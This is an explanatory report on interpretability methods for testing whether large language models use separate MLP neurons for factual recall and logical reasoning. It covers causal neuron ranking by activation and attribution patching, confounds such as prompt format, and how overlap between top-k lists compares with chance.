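# Do factual recall and logical reasoning use separate neurons in large language models? What overlap between top causal neurons can show

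## The claim and the background it needs

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, recall facts from their training data and also draw conclusions from statements that were not in that data. One hypothesis is that separate sets of neurons handle factual recall and logical reasoning.

Factual recall is answering from information stored in a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. For example, a model that continues the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris" must get the answer from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Logical reasoning, in the narrow sense used here, is deriving an answer from premises in the prompt by their logical form. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) tested two models with questions such as: "All blints are snicks. Hannah is a blint. Is Hannah a snick?" Blints are made up, so a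 model can't have learned about them in training, but the answer follows from the form of the premises.

The question about Hannah the blint uses invented words so that a model can't answer it from memory. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, give an example of a reasoning question that says Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model could ignore both premises and still answer correctly from memory. Most real questions mix recall and reasoning in this way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, therefore treat retrieval and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, and place a task on it by how much the model has to transform information to reach the answer. The questions about the capital of France and Hannah the blint are near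 opposite ends, where any difference in neurons should be easiest to see.

The measurement people usually offer for the hypothesis ranks a model's neurons, separately for recall and logic prompts, by how much each one affects the model's preference for the correct answer. The k highest neurons, say 100, form a "top-k set" for each kind of prompt, and the measurement counts the neurons that appear in both sets. In its strongest form, the hypothesis predicts that this count is zero, so that no "factual memory" neuron is also a "logical routing" neuron. No published study appears to report that result, so this report treats it as a conjecture with no particular author.

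### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. In Qwen3-8B, one of the two models in Kean and Boix-Adsera's study, each vector has 4,096 numbers and there are 36 layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) credits the idea to Elhage and colleagues in 2021. Videla, in *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, compares it to a shared scratchpad. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

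Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads move information between positions. In "The capital of France is", the model has to produce the answer at "is", one position after "France", so some head must carry information about France forward. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called the feed-forward block) transforms the contents of the residual stream at each position separately.

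A neuron, in the sense used throughout, is one hidden unit of an MLP block; Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define the word in the same way. It does very little. From the residual stream it computes a single number, its activation. It then multiplies one fixed vector by that number and adds the product back to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe. Leaving aside constant terms, a block with n neurons therefore adds

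a₁(x)·w₁ + a₂(x)·w₂ + … + aₙ(x)·wₙ

where x is the vector that enters the block, aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is that neuron's fixed output vector. Only the activations depend on the prompt. A neuron can push the stream along its own direction, weakly or strongly, or backwards if its activation is negative, but it has no other direction to push in.

GPT-2 XL, an early model that is small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A top-100 set in that model holds about one neuron in three thousand. An attention head or an MLP block, called a component from here on, is a far larger unit. Whether recall and logic share parts always depends on the size of the parts, because two tasks can depend on the same MLP block but use different neurons inside it.

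Researchers test whether a neuron matters for a task by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero, its average, or its value on another prompt, and then checking how the model's output changes. In the formula above, this replaces aᵢ(x) with a number that doesn't depend on x and leaves the rest unchanged. Observing activations alone gives weaker evidence, because a neuron might fire on every prompt about geography and contribute nothing to the word "Paris". A circuit is the subset of a model's units that a particular method identifies as causally responsible for a task. A different method or cut-off can identify a different subset.

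In the phrase "logical routing", routing means directing information to where the model uses it, as opposed to supplying the information. Factual recall needs routing too. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) shows this in an unusual transformer with a separate bank of memory modules and a router that selects among them. Zeroing the modules reduced recall of single facts to nearly nothing, and so did zeroing the router, even though the memory's contents were still in place. The two roles are harder to distinguish in an ordinary transformer, but there too, routing information does not by itself make a neuron a logic neuron.

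Superposition complicates any account of what neurons do. A model may represent more features (roughly, concepts) than it has neurons, so that features have to share neurons. If that happens often, two tasks can use the same neuron for different computations. They can also share a computation even though different neurons rank highest by causal effect for each task. For years superposition was the leading explanation for neurons that fire on unrelated inputs, and it was one reason many researchers gave up on studying single neurons.

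That view is now in dispute. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, that the classic examples of superposition had more ordinary causes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated prompts, for the password cracker John the Ripper in one and for the author of the fourth Gospel in the other. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has doubts about the optimistic reading. Hindustan Times reports that he worries understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture.

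The John neuron suggests that two tasks may share a neuron simply because their answers contain the same token, regardless of how the model arrived at those answers.

### Three meanings of "separate circuits"

Someone who says that recall and logic use separate circuits could mean any of these:

1. Disjoint rankings: the top-k set for recall and the top-k set for logic have no neuron in common.
2. Separate removal: it is possible to take away recall and leave logic working, and to take away logic and leave recall working.
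3. Independent modules: the model contains two mechanisms, and each computes its result without using the other.

An overlap figure measures only how disjoint the rankings are. People usually conclude from it that the two abilities can be removed separately or that they are independent modules, which are much stronger claims. Separate removal also doesn't establish independence. A driver can turn off a car's radio and keep the headlights on, or the reverse, but the two aren't independent because they run on the same battery.

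The literature does include disjoint rankings, but for a different pair of abilities. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) distinguishes operational from structural difficulty in planning problems. For one layer of Qwen 3.5 27B, it correlates each of 5,120 units with these two dimensions and finds no overlap between the 50 units most selective for each. This result is the closest in form to a report of zero overlap, but it differs in three ways. Both abilities are kinds of planning. The units are ranked by correlation rather than ablation. They are also coordinates of the MLP block's output, whereas neurons in the strict sense are inside the block.

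Each list of 50 also covers only about 2% of the selective units, since by the study's own criterion 2,643 units were selective for one dimension and 2,317 for the other. Predictions of difficulty were worse with the top 50 alone than with the full layer, so useful information lay outside the lists. The paper nonetheless treats the lack of overlap between the lists as a sign that the two kinds of reasoning "occupy distinct subspaces". The lists don't establish that, and anyone who finds no overlap between the top neurons for recall and logic could overreach in the same way.

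In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) carry out a causal version of the measurement on a larger scale. They identify the neurons causally involved in each of 46 tasks and measure the overlap for every pair of tasks. Their prompts come in matched pairs that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so that the ranking of neurons reflects what that detail changes. The tasks span language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Logic falls under formal reasoning, but factual recall is not one of the four domains.

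Claims that each ability can be removed separately are easier to find. The claim closest to the hypothesis as stated comes from Fartale and colleagues. They report that disabling the parts they had linked to recall lowered factual accuracy by about 15% and left reasoning almost unchanged, and that disabling the reasoning parts had roughly the reverse effect. The experiment used 60 questions. The abstract mentions three model families, but the methods describe only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper doesn't report how many top neurons the two abilities share, and readers can't work this out from the drops in accuracy because the intervention affected layers, heads and neurons together.

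Kean and Boix-Adsera find a much sharper effect with a different kind of unit, a subspace, which is a small set of directions in the residual stream. They look for one that carries the model's judgement of whether an argument is valid, and in the middle layers one or two directions are enough. Removing these directions reduces accuracy on simple syllogisms to chance and largely spares factual knowledge, while keeping only these directions preserves accuracy on the syllogisms and severely damages factual knowledge. This is good evidence that it is possible to remove one ability without the other. But thousands of neurons in earlier layers can each add a little to the same direction, and any of them may also add to other directions, so the finding does not determine whether the top neurons for logic and for recall are the same.

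Independent modules are the hardest of the three to show, even in a model built with a separate memory. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* tested the transformer with the memory bank on questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy on new combinations fell to near zero whichever part the experimenters zeroed: the memory contents, the router, or the ordinary attention and MLP layers. The paper says its interventions "do not prove a clean symbolic module boundary". An ordinary transformer has no separate memory bank. All its neurons add to one residual stream, and every later layer takes its input from that stream.

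### Where the idea comes from

Neuropsychologists used the test of separate removal before language models existed. They call a positive result a double dissociation, meaning that damage to X harms ability A but not B, and damage to Y harms B but not A. They want both halves because if an injury ruins A and spares B, A may simply be the harder task, which any injury would have ruined first. In a well-known pair of cases from memory research, Henry Molaison could hold a few digits in mind after brain surgery in 1953 but could hardly form a lasting memory, while a patient known as K.F. had great trouble holding digits in mind but learned normally over the long term. With a language model, the experimenter can choose the lesion exactly and undo it afterwards. Some current work draws directly on research into the brain. Kean and Boix-Adsera start from evidence for a human brain network specialised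 for formal reasoning, distinct from the language network, and ask whether models have anything similar.

The memory half of the hypothesis goes back to 2021, when Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks work as key-value memories. In the formula above, the activation aᵢ(x) measures how well the input matches a pattern, called the key, and wᵢ is the value the neuron adds. In their summary of this history, Wang and colleagues place the stored facts mainly in the lower and middle layers.

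In 2022 Dai and colleagues introduced "knowledge neurons", which *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information* (2026) describes as individual neurons causally tied to specific facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) has since argued that such neurons route information rather than store it. Also in 2022, Meng and colleagues scrambled a model's input at the subject of a sentence, so that it lost the right answer, and then restored its internal states piece by piece from an undamaged run to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues could rewrite individual facts by changing weights there.

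For reasoning, Wang and colleagues cite separate experiments from 2023, by Stolfo and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, as evidence that upper layers matter for arithmetic and multi-step reasoning. Together with the evidence on recall, these studies suggest that lower layers handle memory and higher layers handle reasoning. Wang and colleagues warn that the findings "do not imply a strict separation", and they use this division only as a hypothesis to test. It also describes whole layers, each containing thousands of neurons, rather than individual neurons.

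The question matters for model editing. If facts had their own neurons, an engineer could change those neurons to correct an outdated fact or delete a dangerous one without harming the model's reasoning. If recall and reasoning share neurons, the same edit may damage both. A deletion can also fail by hiding knowledge instead of removing it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to do this with hazardous knowledge.

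## How neurons are ranked by causal effect

Counting shared neurons requires two ranked lists, one for recall and one for logic. To make each list, researchers usually write pairs of prompts and discard the pairs the model gets wrong. They then choose a measure of how strongly the model prefers the right answer, score every neuron by its effect on that measure, and rank the neurons by their total scores across all pairs. Han and colleagues used this procedure for the 46 tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. Four of those tasks test logic, so the paper's choices are a good guide to what a comparison with recall would involve.

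### Prompts and the output measure

Han and colleagues use minimal pairs, which are matched prompts that differ in one detail, and that detail must change the correct answer. A recall pair might be "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". A logic pair might be the question about Hannah the blint, once with the premise "All blints are snicks" and once with "No blints are snicks". One prompt in each pair is the original and the other is the alternative. A neuron with the same activation on both can't explain why the answers differ, so it scores zero.

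The two prompts have to match in every other respect. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), a mismatch in surface form, length or tokenization adds incidental effects of wording to the comparison. "France" and "Burkina Faso" make a bad pair if the second name takes more tokens, because the words after the names no longer line up between the prompts. Han and colleagues excluded every pair whose prompts had different numbers of tokens.

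The ranking also depends on which detail changes within a pair. Swapping France for Italy finds neurons that are sensitive to the country, while swapping "capital" for "currency" would find neurons that are sensitive to the relation, and these may be different neurons. Some of Han and colleagues' logic pairs change a quantifier, such as "all". If the recall pairs change a name and the logic pairs change a quantifier, the two lists could differ because names and quantifiers affect different neurons.

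Han and colleagues then kept only the pairs on which the model answered both prompts correctly, and they required at least 60% of a task's pairs to pass this filter. A model that guesses between two options gets both prompts right a quarter of the time, so some pairs pass by luck. If a model either knows both answers in a pair or guesses both, then at a pass rate of exactly 60% it would know the answers to about 47% of the pairs and guess correctly on another 13%. Roughly two in nine of the pairs kept would therefore be lucky guesses.

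The output measure is usually the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the other prompt. For the France prompt, it is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A neuron that raises both logits equally does not change the difference.

Some researchers use probabilities instead, and the choice matters when prompts vary in difficulty. If only the two candidate answers are considered, a fall in the logit difference from 8 to 6 lowers the probability of the right answer by about 0.2 percentage points, while an equal fall from 1 to −1 lowers it by about 46 points. A ranking based on probabilities therefore gives most of the weight to prompts that are hard for the model.

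### Activation patching

The most direct way to score a neuron is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and records every activation, then runs the Italy prompt again, replacing one neuron's activation with its value from the France prompt and letting the rest of the computation continue. If this raises the logit difference, Paris minus Rome, from −4.0 to −3.6, the neuron's causal score for this pair of prompts is 0.4.

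Patching also works in the other direction. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put the alternative prompt's value into the run on the original prompt and measure how much worse the output gets. The two directions can give different results if two neurons carry the same information. Restoring either one may be enough to bring back "Paris", but removing either one may have no effect because the other is still there.

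Both versions use a value that the neuron has on a similar prompt. Han and colleagues prefer this to setting the neuron to zero, because zero can lie outside the neuron's normal range, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to what the neuron does.

The drawback is the amount of computation, because every neuron needs its own run of the model on every pair. For GPT-2 XL and 1,000 pairs, that is over 300 million runs. Scoring each neuron separately at each token takes even more. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

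### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all of these effects together. It relies on the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train models, gives the gradient for every neuron in the model. The score of neuron i on one pair is

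scoreᵢ = (zᵢ on the original − zᵢ on the alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ is the neuron's activation and L is the logit difference. Each pair takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many neurons there are.

Here are three invented neurons, with France as the original and Italy as the alternative:

| Neuron | Activation, France | Activation, Italy | Difference | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
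| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| B | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

Neuron A ranks first because it has a fairly large value in both columns. Neuron B ranks last because the choice between Paris and Rome barely depends on it, although it responds most strongly to the change of country and would rank first by activation alone. The output is very sensitive to neuron C, but that neuron's activation hardly changes.

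The formula assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size, and in a real network it often isn't. Suppose neuron B's gradient is 0.01 at its Italy value but climbs steadily to 0.41 as the activation moves towards its France value. The real effect of the whole change is then 1.05, twenty-one times the estimate, and B belongs at the top of the table. In the notation of calculus, the real effect is

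g·d + ½·h·d² + …

where d is the difference in activation, g is the gradient at the start, and h is the rate at which the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. For neuron B, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 1.00.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that this second term is the main source of error and that it comes mostly from the later parts of the network. They find almost no correlation (0.04) between the term and the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, so examining a neuron alone cannot show whether its score is reliable. Their remedy is to calculate the second term directly for units whose scores look doubtful.

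Kramár and colleagues describe another error, which arises when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A neuron affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.01, and the neuron drops far down the list.

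In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy compared the estimates with real activation patching and found a fairly weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27. They scored edges, the connections between components, rather than neurons. The second error term grows with the square of the change, so the estimate may be more accurate for a single neuron, which usually changes the residual stream much less than a whole component does. Han and colleagues point out that attribution patching performs close to the best available methods on a standard benchmark.

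These errors matter a lot for an overlap count because a neuron counts as shared only if it is in both lists, so one bad estimate in either task is enough to remove it. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimated scores to choose candidates, then checking those candidates with actual activation patching. This removes neurons that don't belong in the list, but it can't recover a neuron whose estimated score was too low for it to be checked.

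### Integrated gradients and relevance patching

Integrated gradients replace the single gradient with an average over several points between the alternative and the original. Neuron B's gradient climbs steadily from 0.01 to 0.41, so its average is 0.21. Multiplying this by the difference of 5.0 gives 1.05, the correct effect. The method is designed for cases like this, where the output measure is flat at the starting point but not further along.

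The gradients can be averaged over more than one path. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) distinguish a version that gradually turns one input into the other from a version that changes the internal activations directly. The first version scores all components at the same time, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. However, according to Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, it gives every step along the path equal weight, even if nearly all of the change in a neuron's activation happens in one step. They propose weighting each gradient by how much the activation changed in that step.

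Averaging also takes more compute because it requires a separate gradient for each point. Zhang and Wang put the compute for integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

Relevance patching keeps the difference in activation used in attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a different coefficient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calculates this coefficient by working backwards from the output and dividing the credit for the answer among the units in each layer, so that the total stays roughly the same from layer to layer. To do this, it treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the scaling factor that normalises each vector. These are among the places where an ordinary gradient is most likely to be misleading. Relevance patching takes the same amount of computation as attribution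 patching.

They tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts such as "After Bob and Alice went to the shop, Bob gave a book to", where the right answer is "Alice". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.006 with real activation patching, while relevance patching reached 0.956. The test covered whole MLP outputs in one kind of sentence, so it doesn't show how well either method ranks individual neurons. Still, it suggests that two causal scoring methods could give quite different lists of top neurons for the same task.

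### Adding up and sorting

Each neuron now has one score per pair, and the scores vary widely. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects in GPT-2 small and still found large differences between prompts from the same task. Ranking neurons for the whole task therefore requires combining these scores. Han and colleagues add them up, keep the neurons whose total is positive, and take the top 0.1%, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

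Summing a neuron's scores across pairs causes a problem for recall in particular. In a set of 200 pairs about different countries, a neuron that stores only the capital of France might score 2.0 on one pair and zero on the rest, for a total of 2. A neuron that contributes 0.05 to every pair totals 10. The top of the recall list will therefore favour neurons that help with many facts over neurons that hold one fact, although people usually mean the second kind when they talk about "factual memory" neurons. This is less of a problem for logic, because the same rule applies to every question about blints and snicks.

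Keeping only positive totals also removes neurons that work against the correct answer. A neuron that pushes down the wrong answer still gets a positive score, since it widens the gap between the two answers. But if neuron A in the table had a gradient of −0.40, its score would be −1.00, and it would disappear from the ranking despite having the largest estimated effect of the three. Recall and logic could share many such neurons, for example ones that suppress confident answers, and a positive-only ranking would miss all of them. Kramár and colleagues instead take the absolute value of each score before averaging, so a neuron's positive scores on some pairs don't cancel its negative scores on others.

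The length of the list also matters. On a subject-verb agreement task in Pythia-70M, a very small model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance, so a top-100 list would leave out most of the neurons involved.

### Choices that can create or hide a difference

Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "The capital of France is" and scores neurons only at the final token, "is", as Han and colleagues do in all their tasks. Any neuron that affects the answer only through its activity at "France" gets no score, including any early-layer neuron that responds to that name. Attention heads may carry its contribution forward to "is", where other neurons use it and are scored instead. The recall list would then mostly contain neurons that turn retrieved information into an answer. Those neurons might also be useful in logic, which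 would make the overlap look high even if the neurons that retrieve facts have no role in logic. Or they might be specific to city names, which would make the overlap look low.

Scoring every token doesn't make the two tasks equal either. The models process tokens from left to right, so activations are identical in both prompts of a pair until the first word that differs. In the recall pair, neurons can get a nonzero score only at "France" and "is". The logic prompts differ from the first word, so neurons can get a nonzero score at every token of the question.

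Using different answer formats is probably the easiest way to produce a false difference between recall and logic. The recall prompt ends in a blank that the model fills with a city, while the logic prompt requires a yes or no. Neurons that promote "yes" over "no" will rank high for logic, but there is no reason to expect them in the recall list. A fairer logic prompt would also end in a blank: "All blints are snicks. All wugs are trabs. Hannah is a blint. So Hannah is a". The right answer is "snick", and replacing "Hannah is a blint" with "Hannah is a wug" changes it to "trab". This version also changes a noun instead of a quantifier, so it is closer to the swap of France for Italy. Alternatively, the researcher could turn the recall prompt into a yes/no question.

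Wu and colleagues found evidence that prompt format alone can separate circuits. They identified the circuit that GPT-2 small used for each of 1,000 prompts, which all tested subject-verb agreement but followed different templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. If the templates in one group had been labelled "recall" and those in the other "logic", the result would have looked like proof that recall and logic use separate circuits.

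Format doesn't always have such a large effect. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that, on average, 73% of the attention heads linked to a task were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it. The two findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues counted edges, which are much finer units than heads. Neither study counted neurons, so it is still unknown how much of a difference between two neuron lists could come from format alone.

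Difficulty could also be a confound. Han and colleagues' models averaged 81% to 85% accuracy in each of the four domains, so difficulty was roughly balanced. It might not be balanced in a simple comparison of capitals with syllogisms. If a model names nearly every capital but fails many syllogisms, the filter keeps almost all of the recall pairs but only the easiest logic pairs, which the model may solve without any logic.

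The question about Hannah has this weakness. A model could get both versions right by answering "yes" whenever the prompt contains "All" and "no" whenever it contains "No". The top neurons would then be the ones that implement this shortcut. Adding questions in which "All" leads to "no" would expose it, for example: "All blints are snicks. Hannah is not a snick. Is Hannah a blint?"

### High scores and stored facts

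Even with well-chosen prompts and exact scores, a neuron can affect an answer without storing any of it. Balogh's *Darkness Visible* provides evidence of this. Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' method for finding "knowledge neurons", which uses integrated gradients, to the 3,072 final-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small on 20 factual prompts. He had already identified 27 of these neurons as a routing group, which adjusts predictions according to how predictable the text is. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt belonged to that group, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance.

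The comparison with chance is weaker evidence than it looks, as Balogh acknowledges. The method selects neurons with a large influence, and routing neurons have a large influence by definition, so random neurons are too easy a baseline. The overlap between prompts is stronger evidence, since eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. If the top neurons stored particular facts, different ones should have ranked highly when the answer changed from Paris to Jupiter.

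Balogh then set the top 20 neurons to zero. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas it should have fallen if these neurons stored the facts. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", so removing them makes the factual answer more likely. If so, they work against the correct answer, and a ranking that kept only positive scores might have excluded many of them.

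This result does not generalise very far on its own. *Darkness Visible* is a single-author preprint that covers 20 prompts in one small, old model. Dai and colleagues worked with BERT, a different kind of model that reads text in both directions, and Balogh does not settle whether their neurons store facts there. Most importantly, he found no comparable routing group in any of the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small, whereas Meng and colleagues' evidence for stored facts points to the middle layers. The experiment therefore shows that a high score does not prove that a neuron stores a fact, but it leaves open whether MLP neurons in general do.

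Dai and colleagues' method also differs from the one in the table of invented neurons because it compares each neuron's activation with zero, not with its value on a matched prompt. A neuron that is equally active for France and Italy can score high by their method, but it scores zero in a minimal pair. Minimal pairs should therefore remove many general-purpose routing neurons from both the recall list and the logic list. Otherwise, these neurons could fill the top of both lists and produce a large overlap that has little to do with facts or logic.

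Correlation is an even worse guide to causal effect. Kadir and colleagues tested this in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information*, where five models had to copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. They ranked units by causal effect, setting each unit to zero and measuring how much less likely the correct answer became. They also ranked units by correlation, measuring how well each unit's activation distinguished these prompts from ordinary ones. The two rankings had the same top unit in only one of the five models. In three others, the top units were different but in the same attention head, and in the last they were in different heads.

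The study's "neurons" are individual dimensions of an attention head's output rather than MLP neurons, and its task is copying from the prompt rather than factual recall. Each model had a single run, and the comparison covers only the top unit, so the two rankings might agree more across their top 100. Still, both rankings were for the same task in the same model. A researcher who ranked recall neurons by ablation and logic neurons by correlation could find little or no overlap just because the ranking methods differ.

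## How overlap is calculated and compared with chance

To measure overlap, a researcher ranks a model's neurons for recall and for logic with the same method, then counts the neurons near the top of both lists. The count means little until we compare it with the overlap between two random lists, which share a few neurons by chance, and between two lists for the same task, which rarely match perfectly.

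### Overlap formulas

Here are two invented lists of five neurons, with the largest causal score first:

- Recall: 8, 3, 12, 20, 41
- Logic: 12, 8, 33, 57, 60

Neurons 8 and 12 are in both lists, so the intersection count is 2. The Jaccard index divides this by the number of different neurons in the two lists together, which is 8, and gives 0.25. The overlap coefficient divides it by the length of the shorter list, which is 5, and gives 0.40. If A and B are the two sets,

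Jaccard index = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

overlap coefficient = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Two papers can report the same overlap as 25% and 40% if the first gives the Jaccard index and the second gives the fraction of each list that is shared. When both lists have k neurons and share s of them, the Jaccard index is s/(2k − s), so lists that share half their neurons have a Jaccard index of 0.33. A Jaccard index of J corresponds to a shared fraction of 2J/(1 + J).

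The formulas' results differ more when the lists have different lengths. If a recall list of 20 neurons lies entirely inside a logic list of 200, the overlap coefficient is 1 and the Jaccard index is 0.10. Researchers who select every neuron above some score, instead of a fixed number, often get lists of unequal length, so readers need both lengths to interpret the result.

### What random lists share

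Chance overlap is the overlap to expect between two top-k sets drawn at random from the same N neurons. Each neuron in the logic list has a probability of k/N of also being in the recall list. There are k neurons in the logic list, so the expected number in both is k²/N. The exact probability of sharing s neurons comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

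P(s) = C(k, s) · C(N − k, k − s) / C(N, k)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. For s = 0, and k much smaller than N, this is very close to exp(−k²/N).

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. For that model the formulas give:

| Neurons in each list | Expected number shared | Probability of sharing none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 98% |
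| 500 | 0.5 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 1,170 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 8.7 | 0.02% |

Two randomly chosen lists of 100 neurons have no neurons in common 98% of the time. Finding no overlap between the top 100 neurons for recall and the top 100 for logic therefore can't show whether the two abilities use strictly separate neurons or neurons distributed independently of each other. Zero overlap becomes statistically significant at the usual 5% level only once each list has about 1,170 neurons.

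That threshold is roughly the square root of 3N, so it is lower in smaller models. It is 960 neurons for GPT-2 XL and about 830 for a model with 229,376 neurons, the smallest total in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Lists made by taking a fixed percentage of neurons can also be too short. Random lists as long as the top-0.1% lists in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* would have no neurons in common 8% to 27% of the time, depending on the model.

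Short lists are still useful for detecting overlap. If each list has 100 neurons, the probability that they share at least one by chance is 2%, and the probability that they share two or more is below 1 in 4,000. So short lists can show that two tasks share more neurons than chance predicts, but they can't show that the tasks share fewer, which is what strict separation would require.

A researcher might also make several recall lists, say for capitals, languages and birthplaces, and check which neurons appear in all of them. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) derives the chance overlap for any number of rankings by counting the ways to draw the lists so that they all share exactly a given number of neurons. On average, m random lists of k neurons from a total of N share N·(k/N)^m neurons. For three lists of 1,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, this is about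 0.005, so even one neuron in all three would be surprising.

### Layers and all-purpose neurons

These calculations assume that every neuron is equally likely to reach the top of a list, which isn't true. Han and colleagues found that the top neurons for all four of their domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, though the language domain also had many in early layers.

Suppose both lists of 1,000 neurons come entirely from the same 8 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Those 8 layers contain 114,688 neurons, compared with 458,752 in all 32, so the overlap expected by chance rises from 2.2 to 8.7 neurons. The probability of zero overlap falls from 11% to about 0.02%, so finding none would be good evidence of separation within those layers. An overlap of 9 neurons, which has a probability below 1 in 2,000 under the calculation that ignores layers, is close to the number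 expected by chance. Ignoring layers can therefore hide real separation or create false evidence of sharing.

A layer-matched control corrects for this. Each random list takes the same number of neurons from every layer as the real list did. The expected overlap is then

a₁b₁/n₁ + a₂b₂/n₂ + … 

where, for each layer, a is the number of neurons in the recall list, b is the number in the logic list, and n is the total number of neurons. If every recall neuron were in the lower half of the model and every logic neuron in the upper half, all the terms would be zero, and so would the overlap. This would support the older idea that lower layers handle memory and higher layers handle reasoning. It would say nothing about whether neurons in the same layer specialise.

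*CASS* (2026), a paper on merging models trained for different tasks, compares tasks one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It selects the 20% of neurons that contribute most to each task in each of the 28 layers, and describes the Jaccard indices between tasks as "generally low in the selected layers". Two random sets of that size have a Jaccard index of about 0.11 on average, so a "low" index could be above or below chance. Selecting 20% in every layer also means that a layer that barely affects the task contributes as many neurons as one that is essential to it.

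Matching layers doesn't correct for neurons that score high on almost everything, like the ones Balogh found near the top for most of his factual prompts. If a model had 50 neurons that reached the top 100 for nearly any task, recall and logic would share about 50 of their top 100 neurons, and so would recall and subject-verb agreement.

A score-matched control can show whether this is happening. The researcher scores every neuron on several other tasks and groups neurons with similar average scores. The researcher then draws a random list with as many neurons from each group as the real list has, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If recall and logic share 55 neurons and the random lists usually share 48 to 60, the two tasks have no special connection beyond their use of generally important neurons. They still share those neurons, as the simple comparison would show, and removing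 them could damage both abilities.

Sometimes the overlap is so large that the choice of control hardly matters. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that contradict a model's memory, such as one stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball. They ranked attention heads by their influence on whether the model follows the prompt or its memory, then compared the rankings before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In Llama-3.2-3B, 8 of the top 10 heads were the same. The model has 672 heads, so two random sets of 10 would share 0.15 heads on average. Most of the important heads were in the upper half of the model, but drawing only from that half would raise the average to only about 0.3.

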